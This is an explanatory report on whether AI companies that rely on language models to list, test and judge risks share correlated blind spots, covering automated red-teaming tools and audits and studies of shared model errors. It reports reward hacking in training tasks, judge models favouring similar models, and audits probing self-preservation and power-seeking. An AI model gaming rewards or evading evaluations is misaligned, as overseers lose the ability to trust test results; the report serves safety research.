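# Shared blind spots when AI companies use language models to identify risks

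## How AI companies use language models to look for risks

Before an AI company releases a new system, its staff try to work out how the system could cause harm and test for the harms they have thought of. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. They write attacks on the new system, simulate the users and software it will interact with, and grade its behaviour. They can also help with the earlier, less mechanical task of suggesting what might go wrong. If the models tend to suggest the same risks and miss the same ones, several companies could leave the same risk untested, each unaware that the others had missed it too.

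Suppose that three companies are each about to release an agent, an AI system that takes actions for a user as well as answering questions. The agent reads a small firm's email, keeps its calendar and pays its bills. Each company asks a language model how such an agent could cause harm. The three lists differ in wording and length, but all include leaking private data, paying fraudsters and following malicious instructions in an incoming email. None includes the case in which the firm's supplier also has an agent. The two agents exchange messages about a disputed invoice, each takes the other's message as proof that a person has approved the amount, and a payment goes through that nobody approved. All three companies test their agents thoroughly against their lists and get good results. Whether anything like this invented case happens depends on what models leave out and how companies use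 them.

### Terms

A *threat model* describes who or what could cause harm, to whom, how and under what conditions. A *risk scenario* is one specific way in which a threat model could play out. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) give an example from cybersecurity in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*. One of their threat models is that AI helps security experts carry out attacks that only states could manage before. In a risk scenario under it, an expert with a personal grudge builds malware on a par with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and uses it to attack a nuclear reactor. In its April risk assessment, Anthropic (2026), the maker of Claude, similarly sets out a threat model and then the "specific pathways" under it. One threat model can yield hundreds of scenarios, so a company with many scenarios may still have few threat models.

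*Red teaming* means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In *automated red teaming*, a language model writes or improves the attacks. *Coverage* is the share of a stated list of risks or attack types that a search has reached, so a coverage figure means little without knowing what is on the list. In the invented case, for example, each company had complete coverage of its own list.

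A *blind spot* is a real risk that a given search process is unlikely to find however often it runs. A search can also miss a risk by chance, but repeating the search makes that less likely. If one run finds a given risk with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At *p* = 5%, sixty runs succeed about 95% of the time. At *p* = 0.01%, they succeed about 0.6% of the time, so the risk is in practice a blind spot. Blind spots are *correlated* when several models or organisations share them more often than they would if their searches were independent.

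### From a list of risks to a judged test

The work falls into four steps: people or models list risks, turn them into scenarios, generate attacks or tests, and judge the results.

At the listing step, a model can run through many kinds of user, attacker and accident in a few minutes, including some outside the team's expertise. Risks missing from the list tend to be missed later too, because the later steps start from the list. Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which a decision maker asks whether an AI system could help software developers without security training attack critical infrastructure. The decision maker cares only about one jurisdiction and only about developers who already work at the facilities. If the jurisdiction has no nuclear plant, the testers don't need a nuclear scenario. Since these insiders know their target, the testers also don't need to measure skill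 at researching a target from outside. They settle on measuring lateral movement, the ability to get from one machine to another inside a network while still running malicious code.

Those exclusions are deliberate and reasonable for the decision at hand. An accidental exclusion narrows the tests in the same way but has no recorded reason. Gekker and colleagues concede that defining every threat model in advance is often unfeasible, and they recommend revising the list as the tests develop. This is practitioners' advice that they did not test experimentally.

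*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of the second step, writing scenarios, using an open-source tool from Anthropic. A researcher names and describes a behaviour, such as self-preservation. A language model then writes situations that might bring the behaviour out, each with a simulated user, a setting and instructions for the system under test. The number of tests can easily exceed the number of ideas. When the tool's diversity setting is 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten distinct scenarios and four variations on each.

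The choice of model also changes which scenarios appear. Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 political questions for a test of political bias, then varied the model and its tools. The questions became largely neutral with GPT-5 or with web search switched on, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. This finding is about scenario writing on one topic, not risk identification, because the researchers had already decided to test for political bias.

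Models do the largest volume of work at the third step. A tester model can hold thousands of conversations with the target, make up the replies from the target's tools and try another approach when one fails. Testers differ at this step too. Gupta and colleagues gave several models the same scenarios and asked them to bring out quirks the researchers had planted in a target. One quirk was becoming peppier as the conversation went on. On a ten-point scale, most testers produced a gap of about six points between the quirky model and the ordinary one, but GPT-5 produced a gap of one. A company that used only GPT-5 for that test might have concluded that the target barely showed the behaviour, even though it was on the list and had scenarios written for it.

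At the judging step, another model reads and scores the transcripts. On 40 transcripts that Gupta and colleagues had labelled by hand, Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones. That is good agreement, but it was measured on behaviours that somebody had already named. In the invented case, no transcript contains a second agent, so even a perfect judge would not find the risk.

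In its current audits, Anthropic has the judge score every transcript on several dozen dimensions, whatever the scenario was about, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. This can catch some omissions late in the process, such as behaviour that nobody expected in a given setting. Situations missing from the tests are harder to find, because the tester has to come across them by chance first.

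### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) is an early public account that is now mostly of historical interest, but it is unusually clear about what each model did. To find cases where ChatGPT gave illicit advice against its rules, OpenAI could ask GPT-4T, a model of that period, to brainstorm examples such as how to steal a car or build a bomb. OpenAI then trained a separate model to trick ChatGPT into giving each piece of advice. The training reward combined the results from OpenAI's moderation models, rules specific to that piece of advice, and a bonus for attacks that differed from earlier ones.

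So a model did propose attacker goals, but within a category (illicit advice) that the task had already fixed. This fits OpenAI's general description of how the work is divided, in which people help identify issues, examples and attacks, and automation adds examples and attacks at larger scale. Newer work, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red and the red teaming of Google's Gemini 4, continues to automate attack writing.

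People decide which categories of risk to test, at least as OpenAI described its practice in 2024. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe threat modelling as a step before red teaming that starts from the questions "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Internal teams usually make the first decisions, because they have seen early test results and know how the model was developed. Outside experts then refine or broaden the areas of testing. The priorities for the language model GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, while those for the image generator DALL-E 3 leaned towards misinformation and bias. Red teaming also found at least one risk that Ahmad and colleagues class as novel: in speech mode, GPT-4o sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice.

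Microsoft's red team describes each case by the system under test, the actor, the actor's methods, the weakness that lets them succeed and the impact (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*). The actor may be an ordinary user with no bad intent. When planning tests, the team starts with possible impacts and works back to the ways they could happen. Microsoft automates much of this work because the number of products had made fully manual testing impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues credit their software with covering more of the risk landscape, but they give no coverage figure and no list of risks from which to calculate one. They present the software as an addition to human judgement and creativity.

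Anthropic has published the most detail about its auditing tools. In October 2025 it launched Petri, which automates part of what researchers had done by hand. A researcher still forms a hypothesis and designs scenarios. An auditor model then builds the simulated environment and converses with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcripts. The first release contained 111 "seed instructions", short descriptions of what to probe. Anthropic warned that these were too few to explore many edge cases, and that using AI auditors fundamentally limits the tests.

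Three months later, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds. It listed collusion between several AI agents, a risk related to the one that the three invented companies missed, among the situations now covered. It says that most of the effort in creating seeds goes into brainstorming a wide list of behaviours and situations. It recommends drawing on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, but does not list asking a language model as a source. Two auditor models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then ran the 181 seeds, and three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, graded the results, producing 1,086 scores for each model under test. Using several companies' models adds variety to the conversations and the grading, but adds no new seeds.

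The audits have since grown. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 investigation sessions based on a "largely handwritten" list of about 2,100 scenarios. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and a variant of it without safeguards ran the investigations, and Mythos 5 also judged them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses results from the same kind of audit of the newer Mythos 5.2. People outside Anthropic can also use the method. *Inspect Petri*, the version that the non-profit Meridian Labs now maintains, offers any user more than 170 ready-made seeds.

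Anthropic also lists seven potential blind spots of its audit, including multi-agent settings, very long tasks, and conversations in languages other than English. Multi-agent settings are on the list because the investigator model plays all the other agents and may not play them realistically. The term "blind spot" is used more loosely here than in the definition above, since more scenarios of the right kind would fix several of these gaps. The list shows that staff can notice gaps in a model-run process, but it can include only the ones they have noticed.

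In one documented use that comes closer to risk identification, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to many internal discussion channels and a near-final draft of the system card's alignment section, which assesses whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic asked whether the draft left out important concerns. Mythos 5 replied that the list of blind spots omitted some gaps that staff had already identified, such as thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic answered that no feasible number of sessions could characterise behaviours that rare. The review did find omissions, but because Mythos 5 was instructed to compare the draft with internal discussions, it was unlikely to find concerns that nobody at Anthropic had already raised. Mythos 5 had also served as investigator and judge.

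Company safety frameworks are policies in which developers commit themselves to managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would have reached 47%. The frameworks concentrated on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which they would need to do to notice that a threat model was missing. These scores cover written commitments, which may understate what staff do in practice, and companies have revised some frameworks since.

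Companies document in some detail how models write attacks, build test situations and grade results, but these accounts do not show how much companies rely on models to decide which risks to consider in the first place. Where the accounts describe that decision, they mostly describe people making it. The closest they come to a figure is "largely handwritten", which leaves open how the other scenarios were produced and whether the people writing by hand had first asked a model for ideas. People who build language models probably do consult them informally, but that assumption is weak evidence for a claim about the industry.

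### Three links

Correlated blind spots leave the same risk untested at several companies only if three conditions are all met. Models must omit similar things when people ask them what could go wrong. Companies must rely on those models at a point where the omission matters. The other checks in the process, such as experts, outside reviewers or reports of real incidents, must fail to catch the omission in time.

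The companies' accounts are mainly evidence about the second link, and they support a narrower version of it than the invented case assumes. Companies rely heavily on models once they have a list of risks. This can matter even when people wrote the list, because a listed risk will look absent if the tester model cannot bring out the behaviour. A company would need a different remedy for this than for a list that omits a risk.

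There is evidence on the third link that other checks do catch problems. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that it had substantially revised its threat models as a result of drafting a risk assessment and working on it with an internal stress-testing team and the evaluation non-profit METR. Its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section arguing that its threat modelling is sufficient, so the company at least treats sufficiency as a claim it has to defend.

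Some practice tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, which rewarded guessing. Anthropic had tested its training environments for such loopholes beforehand, but the older, weaker models it used missed some of them, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its procedure. Manual review caught the problem early in the training run. A full audit then flagged about half of the computer-use environments as rewarding such hacks or leaving them open. Anthropic later found that weaker models could discover more of the loopholes when given much more computing time and better prompts, so part of the original miss came from too little searching rather than a blind spot in the strict sense. Finding flaws in training tasks is a narrower job than listing risks, but in this case model-led testing missed a large class of problems that human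 reviewers then noticed.

Company documents contain the least evidence about the first link. A company describing its own audit has no reason to ask whether a competitor's model would have missed the same scenarios. To find out, someone has to give several models the same task, compare what each one misses, and work out how much overlap to expect by chance.

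## How to tell whether different models miss the same things

Three companies can each miss a fifth of the risks in a new system and still together test for almost all of them, as long as they miss different ones. Researchers measure the overlap between models' mistakes in several ways, which can produce very different results for the same models. Nearly all the measurements come from questions with known answers, such as exam questions, so they are indirect evidence of whether models miss the same risks.

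### Three teams and 100 risks

In an invented example, a new AI agent has exactly 100 real risks, and three teams each look for them with a different language model. Each team finds 80 risks and misses 20. If the teams' misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so on average all three miss 0.8 of the 100 risks.

Now suppose that all three teams are bound to miss 10 of the risks, perhaps because the models' training text contains nothing like them. Each team misses those 10 and, independently of the others, one ninth of the remaining 90, which is another 10. Each team still misses 20, so its own results look no different. But on average, all three teams now miss about 10.1 of the same risks, those 10 plus about 0.1 others (90 × 1/9 × 1/9 × 1/9).

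The *all-miss rate* is the share of risks that every team misses. It is 0.8% in the first case and 10.1% in the second, so the three teams' pooled lists would cover 99.2% and 89.9% of the 100 risks, respectively.

Adding teams helps only in the first case, where teams miss risks independently. Ten such teams would all miss a given risk about one time in ten million. If the existing teams can't see 10 of the risks, the share of risks that every team misses stays at 10% no matter how many teams join, unless a new team can see something that the others can't.

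### Why comparing two models at a time is not enough

Studies often report the correlation between two models' errors, averaged over many pairs. In the second case above, any two teams both miss 11.1 risks on average, compared with 4 if they were independent, and the correlation between their misses is 0.44. Those figures show that the teams' misses overlap, but they don't determine how many risks all three miss. In every column of this table, each of the three teams misses 20 risks, and any two of them have 11.1 misses in common.

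| Average number of risks that | Lowest possible overlap | Ten invisible risks | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three teams miss | 2.2 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| exactly two teams miss | 26.7 | 3.0 | 0 |
| exactly one team misses | 0 | 23.7 | 26.7 |
| no team misses | 71.1 | 63.2 | 62.2 |

The upper limit is 11.1 because three teams can't share more misses than two of them do. The lower limit is 2.2 because the first team has only 20 misses, but it shares 11.1 with the second team and 11.1 with the third, which adds up to 22.2. At least 2.2 of its misses must be in both overlaps, so all three teams share them. The same pairwise correlation is therefore consistent with an all-miss rate as low as 2.2% or as high as 11.1%.

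Correlation can mislead even when there are only two models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to split the mistakes that two models share into two parts. If the models err at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, they err together at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

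The first term is the overlap that independent models would have, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. With the invented teams' figures, the formula gives 0.04 + 0.44 × 0.16, or about 11%. Two more accurate models can therefore, even if their errors are more correlated, share fewer mistakes than two less accurate ones.

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but they accepted almost as many false claims together (8.9% against 9.8%). With another type, the different-family pairs again had less correlated errors but accepted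 slightly more false claims together (8.9% against 8.4%). The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so whether two models came from the same family was a poor guide to how many mistakes they shared.

### How often every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-miss rate directly for up to 67 models from 21 providers. Chen studied systems that return one of several models' answers, either by voting or by sending each question to the model most likely to get it right. Such a system's accuracy can't exceed one minus the all-miss rate, because when every model is wrong, there is no right answer to choose. Chen also proved the general form of the point in the table above, that for three or more models no statistic based on pairwise correlations can determine the all-miss rate.

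The first results, published in June 2026, seemed to show a substantial shared blind spot. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, all 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. When Chen removed the answer options from a set of graduate-level science questions, every model failed the same 10 of 79. With the options included, there had been no question that every model failed.

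In September Chen published a correction on the project's web page, *CO · FAILURE* (2026). An audit had found that all 17 mathematics failures were evaluation errors, 16 from grading defects and one from a truncated answer. For some questions, the reference answer was in a form such as "x=5" that no response could match. Most of the 10 science questions could not be solved without their answer options. After the corrections, only one question remained that every model failed. It was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and raters judged it ambiguous. No such question remained in the mathematics tests, in competitive programming or among the 54 science questions that were still well posed.

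The bound still holds, but there is no longer evidence that today's models share blind spots on these tests. The answer key was faulty, which looked like a shared blind spot because a faulty key marks every model wrong on the same question. The excess over the pairwise prediction even grew as Chen added models, as it would with a real shared blind spot.

The corrected zeros are not strong evidence of independence either. The best single model answered 98.8% of the audited MATH-500 questions correctly, so it missed about four. The all-miss rate can't be higher than the best model's miss rate, so it could have been at most 1.2% however alike the models were. The science sample has only 54 questions, and if the true all-miss rate were 5%, a sample of that size would contain no such case about 6% of the time. Adding a model to the pool can also lower the all-miss rate but never raise it, and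 67 models give many more chances of a right answer than the three or four that a group of companies might rely on.

Other tests do include questions that every model fails. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 older models all missed the same 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro, or about 1.3%. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one question, and 36 of them did on six others. Some of this agreement arose from flaws in the test.

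*VakyArth* (2026), a test of whether models grasp implied meaning in Indian languages, reports a much higher rate. All four models it covers failed the same 24.7% of items in a task about what follows from a statement, and the same 41.7% of items about social uses of language. If the models failed independently, each would have to fail about 70% of the items in the first task for all four to fail the same 24.7% by chance. This suggests that models can often fail together on a hard task outside mathematics and science, although Chen's correction is a reason to check such items for faults before calling them blind spots.

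That check takes expert time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into three kinds: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a right answer, or the question or its reference answer was defective. According to Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs*, up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, are flawed. After the lab revised the questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second among the models tested. If every model misses the same few percent of questions, faults in the test could therefore account for all of those misses.

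### Whether models give the same wrong answer

Two models can get the same question wrong but give different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often both chose the same option. They did this for each pair of models, using existing results from two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, covered 349 models on about 12,000 questions, and the one from HELM, a Stanford project, covered 71 models on about 14,000 questions.

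When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3% and the chance level was 12.7%. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

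The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong. Two models that fail together on only one question in a thousand could still score 100%. For risk identification, the frequency of joint failure matters more, because a risk missing from two companies' lists goes untested at both, whatever they list instead.

The chance level also assumes all the wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose two thirds of wrong answers go to one attractive option and one sixth to each of the other two. When two independent test takers are both wrong, they would then agree half the time (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36). *VakyArth* deliberately included wrong options that gave the literal reading of a phrase, and models chose them in 59.1% of their wrong answers, compared with 33.3% by chance. Options like these produce more agreement than random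 guessing would, and people who misread a question might well agree in the same way.

The position of the answer options can affect which questions models miss together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter, not the content. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and removing that model left only a weaker pattern.

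Kim and colleagues also ran a hiring simulation, which comes closer to measuring what a whole group of models misses. Each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of these shared rejections are legitimate, since several firms should turn down an applicant who doesn't suit the job. The result shows that using different models doesn't guarantee independent decisions, but it doesn't show how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

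### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA to allow for this. It compares two models' observed agreement with the agreement to expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

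A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and a score of 1 is the maximum. The calculation of how often independent models would agree assumes that each model puts its average probability on the right answer and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right 81% of the time and make the same mistake 0.3% of the time, so they would agree 81.3% of the time. If two models with this accuracy actually agree 90% of the time, their score is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. The full measure also uses the probability a model gives each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as fairly similar.

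Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Kim and colleagues found the same relationship using a different measure. Both studies show a trend among models that developers have since replaced, so they don't measure how similar current models are.

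Similarity between models also affects judging. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and the judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the models' actual accuracy. According to Kim and colleagues, this can happen when a judge accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. An AI company whose judge resembles the model being tested could therefore miss a failure even when the test triggers it.

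### How much overlap to expect

Both measures depend on a *null model*, the assumed pattern of agreement between independent models. Kim and colleagues assume that models choose randomly among wrong answers, and Goel and colleagues assume independent models with given accuracies. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the choice of null model. It defines "monoculture" as agreement beyond what independence would produce. Its criticism applies partly to Nikhil Garg's own earlier work, since he also co-wrote the Kim study.

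The simpler null models leave out the difficulty of the questions. Suppose that no risk is invisible to the three invented teams, but half the risks are obvious and half are obscure. The teams work independently on each risk. Each team misses 5% of the obvious risks and 35% of the obscure ones, so it still misses 20 of the 100. Yet the number of risks that all three miss averages about 2.1, because their misses are concentrated among the obscure ones. A null model that ignored difficulty would predict 0.8, and the difference would look like evidence of some connection between the teams.

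In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

Φ(*aθ* + *d*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* sets how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. They then measured the correlation left over between models once the formula had explained what it could. When they gave every question the same difficulty, strong correlations remained, as in the earlier studies. When they let difficulty vary, most of the excess disappeared, and some correlations changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

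Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not a significant confounder, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. Their test was narrower than that of Jo and colleagues, who asked whether differences between questions could explain the overall level of agreement. Goel and colleagues were trying to explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The second experiment shows why it may be too early to conclude from the first that models are much less alike than the earlier studies suggested. The method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question looks hard if the models in the study get it wrong. If all of those models share a blind spot, the method will rate the affected questions as hard, and that difficulty will seem to fully explain the shared errors.

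Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by keeping the null model fixed and changing the set of language models. When they analysed only OpenAI's models from HELM, they found almost no excess correlation, even though those models probably share much of their design and training. As they added models from other developers, excess correlation appeared among the same OpenAI models. The added models had correctly answered some of the questions that had seemed hard, which showed that those questions were hard mainly for OpenAI's models.

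They repeated the exercise with models they trained themselves on a simpler task, predicting from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Forty models of one type, random forests, looked independent when analysed alone. Their similarity showed once the analysis included other types of model, and finally 25 artificial ones whose successes were random.

A more detailed null model doesn't solve the problem, because Jo and colleagues prove that some null model can make any pattern of answers look independent. In the extreme case, the null model gives each question a hidden setting that determines which models answer it correctly, so no agreement is left to explain. They advise researchers to decide in advance which causes of agreement to treat as expected, compare several reasonable null models, and investigate when the results differ.

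Jo and colleagues followed this advice with the leaderboard data. On HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too uniform for the test to reveal their similarities. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that matched their developers and model families better than their strengths in particular subjects. They concluded that there was some monoculture. Their work weakens the evidence for large excess correlation but does not show that models are independent.

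A risk that every team misses goes untested whatever the reason, but the reason affects how an AI company should fix the problem. Replacing one team's model with human experts may uncover the risk quickly if only similarly trained language models miss it, but may help little if the risk is obscure to everyone. Comparing models with one another can't distinguish these cases, so a study also needs searchers, such as human experts, who might find what the models miss.

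### Missed attacks and false alarms

The kind of mistake a study counts also matters, as a task closer to security work shows. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models on computer activity logs from 51 scenarios, some containing simulated attacks and others only ordinary use. The models had to decide whether an alert was real, or find signs that an intruder had kept access to a machine, moved to another one or taken data out.

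Several models were good at spotting stolen data. On the other tasks, models often reported harmless activity as an attack, apparently because of unusual file or process names or a large volume of activity. Comparing the models' reports makes it fairly easy to catch a false alarm that only one of them raises, but it won't reveal an attack that they all miss. If a single figure for overlapping errors combined false alarms and missed attacks, it could look reassuringly low because the false alarms varied, even if the models missed the same attacks.

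Prompt wording mattered too. Anand and colleagues found that the same change to a prompt could improve one model's results and worsen another's on the same task and data, so overlap measured with one prompt may not hold with another. Ali found that individual models' errors on different questions showed no detectable pattern when each answer was drawn independently, but a pattern appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Part of a model's apparent blind spot may therefore come from how a team set up its search.

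The log study did not measure risk identification, because somebody had already decided what was worth checking for. Each scenario gave the model an alert or a limited set of log lines to start from, and the investigation tasks named the type of activity to look for, such as data theft.

### From set questions to risks nobody listed

Models can do well on exams and still miss the same risks, because an exam question supplies part of what a model would otherwise have to think of itself. Asked whether two AI agents could each mistake the other's message for a person's approval, a model might well answer correctly that they could and explain how. The same model might never mention this possibility when asked what could go wrong with an agent that pays bills.

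Test results can also exaggerate the danger of shared blind spots, because most of these studies record only one answer to each question. A team looking for risks can run a model many times, change the prompt and combine the lists. A risk that three models all omit from their first lists may turn up on the tenth attempt.

The lack of a complete list of risks is harder to work around. The invented example had 100 risks, but a company doesn't know how many real risks its system has. It can calculate an all-miss rate only for risks that somebody has already found, perhaps through experts or past incidents. Risks that nobody has found aren't counted in either the misses or the total.

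Estimating the total number of risks from the overlap between searches still leaves out the risks that none of the searches could find. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population this way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. In the invented case with 10 invisible risks, two teams each find 80 risks and have 71.1 in common, so the method would estimate the total as 80 × 80 / 71.1, or 90. That total includes every risk the teams had some chance of finding, but not the 10 they could not see.

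Gorbett and colleagues offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They show two models a claim and its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. The method misses shared errors when both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. It also can't detect a risk that neither model raises, because there is no pair of claims to compare.

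Lists of risks are also harder to compare than answers to multiple-choice questions. "The agent pays a fraudulent invoice" and "an attacker exploits the agent's payment access" could count as one risk or two, and a broader definition will produce more overlap between lists. Jo and colleagues say it is still unclear what null model would suit free-form text. Research on failures in model-written code and on the similarity of models' open-ended ideas is closer to listing risks, because the models have to produce their own answers.

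## Why language models produce similar ideas

Language models often give surprisingly similar answers when researchers ask them for metaphors, slogans, toy ideas or unusual uses for a hammer. None of the studies below involved asking a model for the risks of an AI system, so they provide only indirect evidence about that task.

Ideas can be similar because one model repeats itself, because several people use the same model, or because different companies' models produce the same ideas. These causes are easy to confuse, but only the last implies that switching to another company's model may not produce different ideas.

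### One model repeating itself

Most of these studies measure similarity with *embeddings*. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that define a direction in space, and texts with related meanings have similar directions. The *cosine similarity* of two texts is 1 if their directions are the same and near 0 if the texts are unrelated. *Cosine distance* is 1 minus the similarity.

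*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models, and describes 25 of them in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The requests were based on real chatbot conversations, and one asked for a social media motto. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for random pairs of answers to different requests.

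The gap between those figures exaggerates the repetition, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used answers from 43 of the same models to measure the similarity of pairs that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on the method for telling ideas apart. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. Models do repeat themselves, but much of the high score comes from answering the same question. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as only a reference for the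 scale.

Counting ideas directly avoids this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read 2,150 answers to a request for a metaphor involving time and note what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90% of the answers, and the next most common image, a thief, appeared in 4.5%. The answers contained 144 different images, although nearly half appeared only in the answers of one model, which had replied with brainstormed lists. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried twelve topics on a newer set of models, and time was one of the least varied. On average across the twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

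People might choose the river just as often, since the image goes back at least to Heraclitus. Neither team has human answers to compare with the models'. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but left it out of their results because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

### People who use the same model

An early experiment, now mainly of historical interest, showed how people can come up with similar ideas without noticing. For *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 33. Each person spent eight minutes on each of four tasks, using the 2023 version of ChatGPT for two and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down", for the other two. In two of the tasks, people suggested improvements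 to a toy or a puzzle. In the other two, they described what would happen in an impossible situation, such as gravity becoming very weak. This is about as close as any of these studies comes to having people identify what could go wrong.

People's ideas lay closer to the average of everyone's ideas when they used ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than when they used the cards (0.28). The difference had a moderate effect size of 0.47 and, with so few people, was only just statistically significant. Each person's own ideas were about as varied with either tool. ChatGPT users had about 15% more ideas, in 27% more categories. They could see that their own lists were longer and broader, but not that other people's lists resembled theirs. A company's safety team would be in the same position, since it rarely sees its competitors' lists.

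*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports a similar trade-off, based on a reanalysis of five experiments by Lee and Chung. Lee and Chung had randomly assigned people to work with ChatGPT, with web searches or unaided, and each person submitted one idea. Outside raters judged the ChatGPT-aided ideas more creative on average, using a score that included how practical and useful they were. The reanalysis compared how much the ideas in each group overlapped and found significantly less diversity with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons, according to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute.

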